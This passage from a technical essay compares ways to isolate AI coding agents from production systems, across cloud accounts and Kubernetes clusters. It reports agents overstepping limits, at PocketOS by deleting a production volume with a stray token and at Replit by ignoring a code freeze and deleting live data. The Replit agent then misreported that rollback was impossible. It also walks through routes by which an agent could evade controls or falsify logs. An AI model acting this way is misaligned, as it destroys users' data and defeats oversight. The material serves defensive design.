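Railway's main change was to extend its 48-hour deletion delay to the API and to backups. The dashboard already kept deleted volumes for that long so that users could change their minds, but the API call that the agent used deleted them at once.

The danger predated the PocketOS incident and did not depend on AI. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer had asked for help on the company's support forum after deleting the wrong volume and losing production data (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the API call deleted volumes immediately and permanently, as documented.

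The delay now appears to work. In a later support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon complained that deletions had no effect. Railway explained that the volume was in its 48-hour waiting period and that it had emailed a restore link. The customer had seen the volume still listed, assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. An agent could easily make the same mistake, though with less harm than before.

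Cursor is harder to assess. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about the deletion, and Leib had asked both for comment. Replies on Cursor's support forum to customers with similar losses give some idea of its position. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, the advice was to require manual approval for destructive commands and not to run Cursor as an administrator on production systems. A reply in *Critical incident* explained that Cursor's protection for files outside a project covers its editing tools but not terminal commands, and that the auto-run setting skips confirmation. Manual approval might have stopped the PocketOS command, though Anthropic found it a weak check.

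### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building and running software with AI, deleted records from a live database. Fortune reports that the user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, had been testing the platform and had declared a "code and action freeze" to prevent changes to production. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Since the commands worked, the freeze can't have locked the database and was probably just an instruction to the agent.

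The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. This was wrong, or at least too pessimistic, because Lemkin recovered the data manually. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, describes the loss as permanent. Fortune's account is more reliable on this point because it draws on Lemkin's own posts and an interview.

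Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said that this should never be possible. He announced that Replit was introducing automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. Separating the databases is a narrower measure than design B. He did not specify in the announcement whether the two databases would be in different accounts or networks, or which credentials the agent would hold.

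The Replit deletion also probably happened differently from the one at PocketOS. The Replit agent removed records from a database, which a program can do over an ordinary database connection, whereas the PocketOS agent deleted the disk that stored the database. If the Replit agent used such a connection, a network rule between development and production could have stopped the deletion, provided that the agent had its own database to work with.

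### The objection from broad credentials

Many engineers instead blamed these incidents on credentials with too many permissions. On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, commenters on Crane's post argued that PocketOS had given an agent destructive access to production and had ignored the principle of least privilege, under which each credential carries only the permissions its task requires. On this view, moving staging to separate infrastructure would have addressed the wrong problem.

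Amazon made a similar argument in March 2026 after a series of outages on its website and app. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error that its systems had allowed to have too broad an impact. This explanation is open to dispute, because internal documents had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents. But it still emphasizes how much one mistake could affect, whoever made it.

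The objection is largely right about PocketOS. The agent was already working in a staging environment, and Abdelwahab describes Railway's environments as a way to stop actions in one from reaching another. That separation failed because an account token was valid in every environment. The case is evidence that a named environment is a weak boundary when one credential works on both sides, but it doesn't show that a separate account would have failed.

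The objection is less convincing in Replit's case. An agent that builds an application must be able to write to the application's database and often delete from it. If development and production share a database, permissions can protect the live records without blocking the agent's normal work only if the agent has a separate set of tables. Replit had to separate the data before narrower permissions could help much.

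Relying on narrow credentials alone is also difficult in practice, because someone has to choose the right permissions for every token and keep them right as the work changes. Crane did not knowingly create a token that could delete the database. The Stack Overflow posts described earlier suggest that people find permissions at least as difficult as network rules.

### Testing the alternatives

A company could keep both environments together and improve its credentials instead. The table shows what each measure would probably have done in the two incidents if the rest of the setup had stayed the same.

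| Measure | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Token for managing domains only | prevents the deletion | not relevant |
| Credential limited to staging or development | prevents it, if production has its own volume | little use while the database is shared |
| Credential that expires after an hour | probably prevents it | little use, because the agent had working access |
| Deletion protection | prevents it only if the agent cannot switch it off | does not protect individual records |
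| 48-hour delay before deletion | makes it reversible | does not protect individual records |
| Credential accepted only from a given network | depends on where staff use the token | little use if both environments share a network |

**Narrow permissions.** In the thought experiment, the company could allow the agent to delete only databases whose names begin with "test-". AWS would then refuse the request in step 3. The company could also tag its production databases and forbid the agent to delete anything with that tag, but it would then have to stop the agent from changing tags. At PocketOS, a token that could only manage domains could not have deleted a volume. Narrowing permissions is the most direct remedy, but a customer can do it only if the provider offers tokens with limited permissions.

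A token limited to staging would have protected a volume that belonged only to production. But if staging and production shared the volume, as the agent's explanation seems to suggest, such a token might have had permission to delete it.

**Short-lived credentials** limit how long a forgotten copy is dangerous. On AWS, the temporary credentials a program gets by assuming a role last an hour by default. If Crane's token had expired after an hour, the copy the agent found in the file would probably have been useless. The agent could still have succeeded if Crane had created the token recently, or if the machine held a login session that could produce a new one. Abdelwahab says Railway's connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk, which would remove this hazard for agents that use it. The PocketOS agent, however, bypassed Railway's safer tools and called the API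 directly.

An expiry time does not stop an agent from misusing a credential it holds legitimately. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a credential that expires after an hour would leave enough time for a similar deletion.

Several providers let customers turn on **deletion protection** for a database, so that deletion fails until someone turns the setting off with a separate request. Alexey Grigorev added this protection after an agent deleted another production database, according to Chandler. The setting works well against an automated tool that would otherwise delete a database as a side effect, because the tool stops with an error.

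Hacker News commenters doubted that the setting would stop an agent. One argued that an agent faced with two steps would look up the second and carry it out. Crane's token had every permission, so the PocketOS agent could have done this if Railway had offered the setting. It might instead have read the error, noticed the word "production" and stopped. The incident doesn't show which it would have done. The protection is much stronger if the agent's credential can't change the setting, which again requires narrow permissions.

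A commenter described another version, in which the first request only returns a list of what the deletion would affect and a one-time code for carrying it out. This would have given the PocketOS agent information it apparently lacked, but an agent could submit the code itself. Crane asked for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. That would be a barrier to agents, but it would also slow legitimate automation.

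Delayed deletion does not depend on persuading the agent to stop, because a person has 48 hours to notice any deletion command it sends. This would have saved PocketOS's data, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, though the service might still have gone down until someone restored the volume. Neither kind of protection would have covered Lemkin's records, because deleting rows leaves the database in place. Recovering deleted rows requires a backup or a rollback function.

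### Credentials that work only from one network

Network boundaries can still play a part in the management interface's decision if the company makes the caller's network a condition of the permission. On AWS, the company could attach this rule to the identities that manage its databases:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
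      "aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-0a1b2c3d"
    }
  }
}
```

The long name in the last lines is the ID of a virtual network. When a request arrives through a private endpoint, AWS adds the ID of the endpoint's network to it. If that ID differs from the one in the rule, AWS denies the deletion, even if another rule allows it. A request sent over the internet has no network ID, and AWS treats that as a mismatch too. Someone who copies the credential to a machine outside the network therefore can't use it to delete a database. Google Cloud's VPC Service Controls and Microsoft's Conditional Access serve similar purposes.

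This rule has a serious weakness in design A. The agent and production share one virtual network, so if the agent can use the network's private endpoint, its requests carry the same ID as those from production's own tools. The company would have to distinguish them by subnet address, which AWS also allows, and maintain another list of address ranges. If the agent has its own virtual network, the ID alone is enough to tell them apart. The second network therefore helps with more than routing, but only if someone writes the policy.

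When writing such rules, the company must list every network from which staff and deployment tools legitimately manage databases, or it will lock some of them out. AWS's own services sometimes make requests on a customer's behalf from outside the customer's network, and these requests may need an exception.

A rule like this probably would not have helped PocketOS, even if Railway had offered one. Abdelwahab writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine, and Crane had made it for Railway's command-line tool. If Crane used the tool on that machine, the rule would have had to allow requests from that machine's network, including the agent's. It would have blocked the agent's request only if PocketOS had managed its domains from somewhere else, such as a deployment server the agent could not use.

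### A separate account with the token still within reach

Design B limits the damage from a carelessly written permission. Suppose the hurried engineer in the original thought experiment writes the same vague permission, but in the agent's own account. It now covers only the databases in that account, which are all test databases. The agent can delete them all without affecting the customer database, because access to another account requires a further grant, as the next section explains.

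This protection disappears if the agent's files include a production credential. The provider checks the credential and its conditions, and unless one of those conditions restricts the caller's location, the request can come from a machine in any account. Separate infrastructure would change only the agent's address in steps 1, 2 and 5 of the traffic table. If PocketOS had moved staging to separate infrastructure but left Crane's token where the agent could find it, the agent could still have deleted the volume in nine seconds.

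It is easy to get this separation wrong on Railway, because an account token covers every workspace that its user has joined. Even if PocketOS had put staging in a new project or workspace, an account token from Crane's login would have worked in both staging and production. To keep the agent out of production, PocketOS would have needed to give it a separate login that was not a member of the production workspace.

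Whether separate infrastructure would have kept the token away from the agent depends on where the file was. Crane says only that it was unrelated to the task, and Abdelwahab says only that it was on the user's machine. If it was in the user's home directory, an agent on a fresh machine with only the source code would not have found it. If it was in the code repository, the company would have copied it into the new environment along with the code.

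## Separate cloud accounts

Design B contained the hurried engineer's mistake because AWS allows a request from one account to another only if a policy in each account allows it. Within a single account, one policy that allows the request is usually enough.

### How AWS decides a request

A request to AWS specifies an action, such as reading a file, and a resource, such as the bucket that stores the file. An agent in the cloud normally acts through a role, an identity that has permissions but no password. AWS issues temporary credentials to any person or program that is allowed to "assume" the role.

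A company grants permissions in two places. An identity policy belongs to a role and lists what the role may do. A resource policy belongs to a resource and lists who may use it. Other policies only set limits and grant nothing. AWS (2025) describes roughly this order of checks:

1. AWS searches every applicable policy for a statement that denies the request. If it finds one, it refuses, whatever the other policies allow.
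2. It checks any limits that the company has set across its accounts, and refuses if they leave out the action.
3. It reads the resource policy. If the caller is in the same account, an "allow" here can be enough.
4. Otherwise it reads the caller's identity policies, and refuses unless one of them allows the action.
5. It checks any limits on the individual role or on the current session.

Suppose that no policy denies a request and that any limits on permissions allow it. Within one account, AWS allows the request if either an identity policy or the resource policy allows it. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* calls this the union of the two sets of permissions. Between accounts, according to AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic*, AWS evaluates the request once in each account and requires both policies to allow it.

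### One careless policy in both designs

AWS's RDS databases have no resource policies, so this example uses a nightly copy of the customer database. The copy sits in customer-exports, a bucket in AWS's file storage service, S3. The production account has the number 222222222222. In design A, the agent's role, coding-agent, belongs to the same account, and its identity policy contains this statement:

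```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The asterisk in the agent's permissions covers every bucket, so the agent can read the customer records in the customer-exports bucket even though that bucket has no policy granting it access.

In design B, coding-agent has the same careless policy but belongs to account 111111111111. The asterisk covers buckets in other accounts too, so the evaluation in the agent's account ends in "allow". In the production account, no policy on the bucket mentions the agent, so AWS refuses the request. To let the agent in, someone with rights over the bucket would have to add this to its policy:

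```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/coding-agent"
  },
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::customer-exports/*"
}
```

Nobody is likely to type the agent's account number and role name by accident, but an engineer might well add the statement on purpose to investigate a failed export and then forget to remove it.

A deny in either account overrides any allow. In AWS's example, both accounts allow a developer in one to save files to a production bucket in the other. The developer's identity policy also denies access to any bucket with "log" in its name, so the developer can't save files to the production log bucket.

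Roles and encryption keys in AWS's key service don't follow the "either policy" rule within an account. Every role has a trust policy that lists who may assume it, and an identity policy can't substitute for that list. AWS also warns that identity policies allowing use of a key have no effect unless the key's own policy permits them.

Both exceptions protect design A less than they seem to. A trust policy can name an entire account instead of a role. Advanced Web Machinery's *IAM policy evaluation logic explained with examples* points out that access then depends on that account's identity policies. The AWS default policy for a new key has the same effect. If the agent shares the account, its access again depends on its own identity policy.

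### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a production role called reports can read customer-exports. Its trust policy names the production account and lets AWS attach the role to machines. The bucket uses S3's standard encryption, which needs no separate permission. The agent can reach S3 and the management interface, and it starts machines for tests as part of its normal work. The table shows whether each mistake alone would let the agent read the copy.

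| Mistake | Design A | Design B, agent has narrow permissions | Design B, agent administers its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's role may read every bucket | yes | no | no |
| Agent's role may assume any role | yes | no | no |
| Agent's role may attach any role to a machine | yes | no | no |
| Bucket policy names the agent's role | yes | no | yes |
| Trust policy of "reports" names the agent's role | yes | no | yes |
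| Someone makes the bucket public | yes | yes | yes |
| Someone leaves a suitable production credential in the agent's files | yes | yes | yes |
| **Total** | **7** | **2** | **4** |

The last column is probably the most realistic form of design B. Companies give an agent its own account partly so that it can create and delete things there without anyone listing its permissions. But an administrator policy allows every action on every resource, including those in other accounts, so the agent's side of the two-sided check is already satisfied and only production's side still protects the customer records.

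Attaching a role to a machine is the least obvious of these routes. In design A, the agent could start a virtual machine, attach the reports role and collect its credentials from the metadata service. The agent in design B can't attach a production role, because AWS's virtual machine service accepts only roles from the caller's own account (NCC Group, *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId*, 2019).

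These totals don't measure relative risk, because the mistakes are not equally likely and the list is incomplete. For example, someone could also share a database snapshot with the agent's account. Overly broad identity policies, the first three rows, are probably the most common mistakes. A May 2025 analysis of 1,000 real environments by the data-security vendor Varonis found tens of thousands of permission rules per AWS account and flagged thousands as too broad or otherwise risky, according to AWSInsider's *New Report Finds Thousands of Risky AWS Policies per Account* (2025). Design B helps most with errors of this kind, but it doesn't prevent the stray credential, which is how PocketOS lost its database.

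A company can make either design safer by encrypting the copy with its own key, so that reading the file also requires permission to use the key. If only the reports role and the holder of the stray credential have that permission, the totals fall to four, one and two. Design A gains a second check without a second account, although an identity policy that allows everything would still grant access to both the bucket and a key with the default policy.

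### Limits that cover a whole account

Companies with several AWS accounts usually group them with AWS Organizations, in which a management account controls the others, called member accounts. Administrators in the management account can attach service control policies, which limit what identities in a member account may do. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that these policies never grant permissions. They apply even to a member account's administrators and its root user, the original login with full access to the account. Because the policies are set from the management account, an agent with full rights over its own member account can't remove them.

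The company could attach this policy to the agent's account:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": ["sts:AssumeRole", "s3:*"],
    "Resource": [
      "arn:aws:iam::222222222222:role/*",
      "arn:aws:s3:::customer-exports",
      "arn:aws:s3:::customer-exports/*"
    ]
  }]
}
```

The agent now can't assume any production role or use its own credential to access the bucket, even if someone in production grants access by mistake. The total in the table's last column falls from four to two. The public bucket remains a problem because the agent can request the file without a credential, and a service control policy only restricts identities in the account. The stray credential also remains a problem because it belongs to a production identity.

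A company can also restrict the resources themselves with resource control policies, which apply to every caller, including those outside the company. A policy on the production account that refused S3 requests from outside that account, with exceptions for AWS's own services, would also block outside access to the public bucket, leaving only the stray credential to address.

In design A, a service control policy on the shared account would also restrict production's tools, unless the company limited the rule to the agent's role by name. A permissions boundary fits better because it caps a single role. It is somewhat weaker, though, because a resource policy in the same account can grant access that the boundary doesn't allow if it names the role's current session.

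An agent that administers its account might also try to escape the limits by removing the account from the organisation. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization*, written for a new service open to a limited number of customers, includes a service control policy that stops users from leaving the organisation, closing the account or changing the roles AWS uses to manage it. Any company could copy these rules for its agents.

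### The management account

Service control policies don't apply to an organisation's management account. A small company may start with everything in one account and later create an organisation from it to give its agents a separate account. The original account, which contains production, then becomes the management account. The company can use these policies to restrict the agents' account, but not the one containing production.

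Putting the agent in the management account would be far worse. When a company creates a member account through the Organizations console, AWS automatically adds the OrganizationAccountAccessRole, which gives full administrative rights in that account to any management account identity allowed to assume it. An agent with permission to assume these roles could administer production and every other member account that has one.

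Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, found that 14% of the organisations in its 2026 sample ran virtual machines in the management account, up from 9% a year earlier. Its data doesn't show how many of those machines ran agents.

Datadog also looked for data perimeters, rules that accept a valid credential only if the request also involves a trusted account or network. Although 96% of the organisations used AWS Organizations, only 55% had a data perimeter of any kind, up from 40% in 2025. 2.3% had built one with service control policies and 0.4% with resource control policies. Datadog counted only policies with certain conditions, which would exclude the policy above, so the share using any service control policy could be higher than 2.3%. The figures still suggest that many organisations have separate accounts without the controls that make the separation hard to undo.

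### Quotas and logs

An agent with no access to production can still disrupt it if the two share a quota. AWS Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, normally lets an account run 1,000 at a time in each region. In design A, where the agent and production share an account, an agent that starts too many test programs could use up that quota, and AWS would then reject production's requests. AWS enforces quotas separately for each account, so the agent in design B can exhaust only its own.

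Separate accounts also make it easier to keep a trustworthy record of what the agent did. AWS's CloudTrail service logs requests to the management interface. In design A, an agent with overly broad permissions could turn off the log or delete its files. With an organisation-wide log, users in member accounts can see that the log exists but can't stop, change or delete it, according to AWS's *Creating a trail for an organization*. By default, only the management account can read the files. An AWS reference layout goes further and collects logs in an account used for nothing else.

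By default, CloudTrail records management commands but not reads of individual files, so the agent could download the contents of the customer-exports bucket without leaving an entry unless the company had turned on logging for it. The organisation's trail also stops recording the account's activity if the account leaves the organisation, which is another reason to forbid leaving.

The account number on each log entry would help investigators tell the agent's actions from those of staff. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of surveyed organisations could not clearly make this distinction. Aembit, which sells access controls for software and agents, commissioned the survey. A separate account would solve the problem only if people didn't also work in it.

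### Roles that trust another account

Few companies will keep the two accounts entirely apart. The agent may need to read production's error logs, for example. The usual method is to create a role in the production account that the agent can assume, with permission to read those logs and nothing else. This trust policy admits only the agent's role:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
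    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/coding-agent"
  },
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole"
}
```

If the engineer replaces "role/coding-agent" with "root", the policy trusts the whole agent account, not only its root user. Any identity in that account can then assume the production role if the agent account's own policies allow it, and an agent that administers the account can write those policies. The damage depends on what the production role may do. The error-log role would expose only some logs, but if the role has administrator access, the separate account no longer protects production from the agent.

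Companies often give such roles too many permissions. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations let external accounts assume roles with highly risky, excessive permissions. At 14% of organisations, external accounts could reach more than three-quarters of all cloud resources. Tenable sells tools for finding such permissions, and its figures cover suppliers, partners and contractors, not accounts that companies set up for their own agents. But a company may well be more careful with a supplier than with its own second account, so excessive permissions may be at least as common between a company's own accounts.

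### The confused deputy

An agent that has no permissions in production may still be able to use a service that does. Security engineers call the service a confused deputy when it uses its permissions for a caller that should not have them.

AWS's *The confused deputy problem* gives the example of an outside firm that monitors its customers' cloud spending. Adapted to design B, the attack has four steps:

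1. The company creates a role in the production account that trusts the monitoring firm.
2. The agent learns or guesses the role's name, which is not a secret.
3. The agent signs up with the monitoring firm as a new customer and enters the production role as its own.
4. The firm assumes the role and shows the agent information about production.

The standard defence is an external ID. The firm gives each customer a different ID and includes it whenever it assumes a role for that customer. The production role's trust policy accepts only the company's ID, so the firm's request on the agent's behalf fails.

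This works only if the firm assigns the IDs and the customer can't choose them. According to FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access*, security researchers at Praetorian checked 90 vendors and found that 37% had implemented the external ID incorrectly. That research is several years old, and some of those vendors have probably fixed the problem. External IDs also don't necessarily separate accounts that belong to the same customer. If the company connects both its accounts under one customer login and the firm uses the same ID for both, an agent with access to that login could still point the firm at the production role.

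AWS's own services can be confused deputies too. Suppose a production bucket's policy lets CloudTrail write log files to it without any conditions. The agent could set up CloudTrail in its own account and have it write to the production bucket. The agent would gain no customer data, but it could fill production's logs with misleading entries. The company can prevent this by adding a condition that CloudTrail must be acting for the production account. Requiring only that it act for the same organisation would not help, because the agent's account belongs to that organisation.

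### One administrator role in every account

Maintaining many accounts by hand is tedious, so companies use templates to create the same roles in all of them. AWS recommends its StackSets tool for this. If the template includes an administrator role that trusts a central tools account, anyone who controls the tools account can administer every account with that role, including the agent's and production, so a single compromised identity can give an attacker control of them all.

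OrganizationAccountAccessRole has the same weakness, although an agent in an ordinary member account can't assume it directly. Datadog has also observed an attacker creating a role and giving it AWS's full administrator policy while moving between accounts. A company can reduce the danger by giving the deployment role in each account only the permissions it needs, and by leaving the agent's account out of any template that production also uses. Shared login systems and deployment pipelines create similar links, which the section on shared services covers.

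### Azure subscriptions and Google Cloud projects

Neither Azure nor Google Cloud requires a matching grant from the caller's side when an identity in one subscription or project uses resources in another.

In Azure, an administrator assigns a role to a user, group or program at one of four levels: a resource, a group of resources, a subscription or a management group, which can contain many subscriptions. Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?* explains that role assignments add up, so a narrow assignment never reduces the access granted by a broad one. Microsoft's *What are Azure management groups?* says that roles assigned to a management group apply to everything below it.

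Suppose the agent and production have separate Azure subscriptions in a management group called Engineering. The Contributor role lets its holder manage almost any resource. An engineer means to assign it to the agent on the agent's subscription but assigns it on Engineering by mistake. Both subscriptions inherit the role, so the agent can now delete the customer database, and the change needed no approval from anyone whose rights cover only the production subscription. A company on AWS could make a similar mistake with a template, but AWS has no organisation-wide policy that grants access by inheritance.

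Google Cloud arranges projects in folders under an organisation. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* defines the effective policy on a resource as the union of its own policy and those it inherits from the levels above. A single grant to the agent's identity, on the production project or any level above it, can therefore give the agent access to production.

Cloud providers also differ in whether inherited limits can be loosened. On AWS, a lower level can't loosen a service control policy set above it. In Azure, a subscription owner can't alter a policy inherited from a management group. According to Google Cloud, an organisation policy set on a project replaces the inherited one unless someone has chosen to merge them. Someone with permission to set policies on the agent's project could therefore lift a restriction that the company meant for every project.

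| | AWS account | Azure subscription | Google Cloud project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must grant access from another unit | both accounts | target or a level above | target or a level above |
| Inherits grants from above | no | yes | yes |
| Lower level can loosen inherited limits | no | no | yes, by default |

Azure subscriptions also commonly share a directory of users and groups, which Microsoft calls a tenant. An agent that can change group memberships might add itself to a group with access to production, and separate subscriptions would not stop it. A tenant's most powerful administrators can also give themselves access to every subscription in it. Microsoft says completely isolating both resources and identities requires more than one tenant.

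On Azure, a second tenant is the closest match to the strong version of design B. However, Microsoft's *Resource isolation with multiple tenants* warns that multiple tenants add complexity and recommends a single tenant if that can meet the customer's needs. Microsoft (2026) describes a single production tenant as ideal for simplicity and user experience, but recognises uses for separate non-production tenants.

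### Independent support

The advice to use many accounts comes mainly from AWS, which knows its own permission system best but also sells the service. Datadog, which sells security software but not cloud accounts, also recommends using many accounts. The practitioners at cloudonaut reached the same conclusion because of the number of rules a single account needs.

The US standards agency NIST offers more independent but less specific support. Its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes testing changes in an environment separate from the live one. The separation can be physical or logical, provided it is strong enough, so either a separate account or careful segmentation could satisfy the control.

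None of the surveys above compares incidents at companies that use separate accounts with incidents at similar companies that don't. In figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, weak identity controls affected 87% of organisations with up to 250 employees and 98% of the largest, while most other kinds of cloud security problem became less common with size. Larger organisations have more roles and permissions, so they have more chances to get one wrong. The figures don't measure whether dividing those roles among accounts made the mistakes less harmful.

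## Separate clusters compared with namespaces in one cluster

On Kubernetes, design A gives the agent a namespace in production's cluster, and design B gives it its own cluster. Network policies can restrict traffic between two namespaces in a cluster, but the namespaces share much more than a network.

A cluster consists of a control plane, which manages it, and a set of machines, called nodes, which run the pods. The main part of the control plane is the API server, the cluster's management interface. It stores the cluster's state in a database called etcd. This state includes the passwords and keys that programs need, which Kubernetes stores as objects called Secrets. On each node, a program called the kubelet takes instructions from the API server and starts or stops containers. Sending commands to the API server, like sending them to the cloud provider, requires no network path to the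 production database.

### What a namespace divides

Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, the project's guidance on sharing a cluster, compares namespaces to folders. The agent's namespace and production's can each contain a database called "db", just as two folders can contain files with the same name. Several other settings also apply within a single namespace. A network policy, for example, selects only pods in its own namespace. A quota caps the processor time, memory and number of objects a namespace may use, so an agent that starts too many test pods reaches its own namespace's limit. Quotas don't cover network traffic.

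Permissions matter most. A role lists the actions its holder may take on each kind of object, and a binding gives the role to a person or program. This binding makes the agent an administrator of the namespace "agents":

```yaml
kind: RoleBinding
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
metadata: {name: agent-admin, namespace: agents}
subjects:
- {kind: ServiceAccount, name: coding-agent, namespace: agents}
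roleRef:
  {kind: ClusterRole, name: admin, apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io}
```

If the engineer creates a ClusterRoleBinding instead, the agent gets the same rights in every namespace, including production. It could then read Secrets and delete pods in production. With two clusters, the same mistake would affect only the agent's cluster.

Even the correct binding weakens design A a little. The standard "admin" role includes permission to change network policies, so the agent could delete the default-deny policy on its own namespace. Production's policy on incoming traffic would then be the only network policy protecting the database. According to the Kubernetes documentation, authorisation is the most important kind of isolation in the control plane, because anyone who can change the other policies can switch them off.

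### What two namespaces share

Both namespaces share the same API server and etcd. Too many requests from the agent can slow production's deployments, though Kubernetes can give some callers priority. Some objects also belong to the whole cluster rather than to a namespace, including storage classes, webhooks that check or alter requests to the API server, and custom resource definitions, which add new kinds of object to Kubernetes.

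Deleting a custom resource definition also deletes every object of that kind in every namespace. For example, if production uses a database add-on that defines a kind of object called Database, deleting that definition deletes every Database object in the cluster, and depending on the add-on, the data may be lost too. An agent that tests Kubernetes software may have a legitimate need to install and remove definitions. In a shared cluster, the company must either refuse the agent this access or give it rights over objects that production relies on.

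The namespaces also share a DNS service, which by default lets any pod look up the services in any namespace. Unless the company restricts these lookups in the DNS settings, the agent can learn the names and addresses of production's services, even if it can't connect to them. According to AWS's *Tenant Isolation*, Kubernetes also can't filter the list of namespaces for each user, so a user with permission to list namespaces sees all of them.

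Add-ons are a more serious problem because many of them have wide permissions in all namespaces. Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025) disclosed a flaw in an add-on that more than 40% of clusters used to route incoming web traffic. Because the add-on could read every Secret in the cluster by default, any program on the pod network had a good chance of taking over the cluster without a credential. Correct permissions for the agent would not have prevented this, but a default-deny network policy that blocked the agent from reaching the add-on probably would have. The maintainers released a fix the same day, and the add-on was retired in March 2026, according to *Kubernetes multi-tenant governance*.

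Kubernetes may place the agent's pod and the database's pod on the same node, where they share a kernel. An attacker who escapes from a container can read every Secret and volume that the node's pods use, and may be able to move to other nodes by impersonating the kubelet. Mainly for this reason, AWS considers the cluster the only strong security boundary in Kubernetes.

### Whether an agent is a trusted tenant

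Engineers call the users of a shared cluster tenants. Soft multi-tenancy relies on namespaces, permissions and policies, and suits tenants who mostly trust one another, such as two teams in one company. Hard multi-tenancy is for tenants who don't trust one another. The Kubernetes documentation describes the two as parts of a spectrum and cautions that neither term has a single definition.

Cloud providers' advice depends heavily on how much a company trusts its tenants. Microsoft's *Best practices for cluster isolation in Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* recommends using namespaces to separate teams and projects, with as few separate clusters as possible. For hostile tenants, it recommends separate clusters and advises against relying on any isolation weaker than a hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Oracle's *Multi-tenancy Best Practices* suggests considering separate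 clusters when tenants have different levels of trust.

A coding agent fits neither category well. The company chose it and assigns its work, as with an employee, but the agent runs code nobody has read and may follow instructions planted by a stranger. Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* treats code written by a language model as untrusted and warns against running it directly in a cluster. If a company accepts that classification, the providers' advice for hostile tenants applies, which favors a separate cluster.

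The classification is too harsh for ordinary mistakes. If an agent runs a delete command against the wrong namespace, the API server will reject it as long as the agent's permissions are set correctly. Shared kernels and add-ons matter mainly when an attacker influences the agent or the agent itself starts looking for ways around a restriction, such as a kernel flaw.

Google Cloud's *Multi-cluster use cases* recommends using as few clusters as possible, but reports that most organisations at least put production and non-production in different clusters, often in different networks and projects too. A company that already does this can run a coding agent in its non-production cluster without creating another one, provided that the cluster has no access to production.

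### The steps between a namespace and a separate cluster

A company can remove the shared parts one at a time. The table shows what the agent and production still share in each arrangement.

| Arrangement | API server and etcd | Cluster-wide objects and add-ons | Name lookup | Node and kernel | Cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace only | shared | shared | shared | often shared | shared |
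| Namespace with dedicated nodes | shared | shared | shared | separate | shared |
| Namespace with small virtual machines | shared | shared | shared | separate kernel, often the same node | shared |
| Virtual cluster | separate | mostly separate | usually separate | often shared | shared |
| Separate cluster | separate | separate | separate | separate | shared |
| Separate cluster and account | separate | separate | separate | separate | separate |

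The options in the middle rows protect different parts of the system, so they are not strictly ranked. Dedicated nodes and small virtual machines protect the place where the agent's code runs, while a virtual cluster protects the management interface. A company can combine them, and should if its agent both runs untrusted code and administers Kubernetes objects.

### Dedicated nodes

The company can reserve some nodes for the agent and others for production, so a container escape puts the agent on a machine that holds no production data. Kubernetes does this with taints and tolerations. A taint on a node keeps pods away unless they have a matching toleration.

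Whoever creates a pod also writes its tolerations, so an agent that can create pods can add the toleration for production's nodes and run its pods there. Google Cloud therefore advises that taints alone can't enforce a policy on untrusted tenants. The company needs an admission policy, a rule that the API server applies to each new object, to reject any pod from the agent's namespace that has this toleration.

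The nodes also still belong to one cluster. According to Kubernetes, dedicated nodes only slightly reduce the risk of leaked information, because a skilled attacker who escapes can use the permissions of the kubelet, or of other pods on the node, to reach workloads elsewhere. Some pods, such as those that manage the network, have to run on every node, so even a node reserved for the agent will run other programs.

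### Small virtual machines and Agent Sandbox

Another way to avoid a shared kernel is to change how the agent's container runs. Kata Containers puts each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. gVisor, which Google sells as GKE Sandbox, places a substitute kernel between the program and the real one.

Sandboxing pods helps considerably with kernel flaws. *GKE* (2026), Google Cloud's feed of security bulletins for its Kubernetes service, published three bulletins on Linux kernel flaws in the first half of May 2026. Two covered flaws that let a program break out of its container and take full control of the node. None of the three affected pods in GKE Sandbox. Google also advised customers not to rely on ordinary containers as a security boundary.

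In June 2026, Google and AWS published bulletins on flaws in containerd, the software on each node that starts containers. The flaws could let someone with permission to create pods take control of the node. According to AWS's *Issue with containerd CRI Plugin* (2026), one of them also allowed code to run in other pods on the same node. Google Cloud warned that GKE Sandbox did not protect the node, because containerd does part of its work before the sandbox starts. Dedicated nodes would have kept the immediate damage away from the database, which is a good reason to use them as well as a sandbox.

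Google Cloud notes that GPUs don't automatically clear their memory between pods, and recommends running untrusted workloads on a dedicated node with its own GPUs. This matters only if the agent's pods use GPUs. Most coding agents don't need them because they call a model that runs elsewhere.
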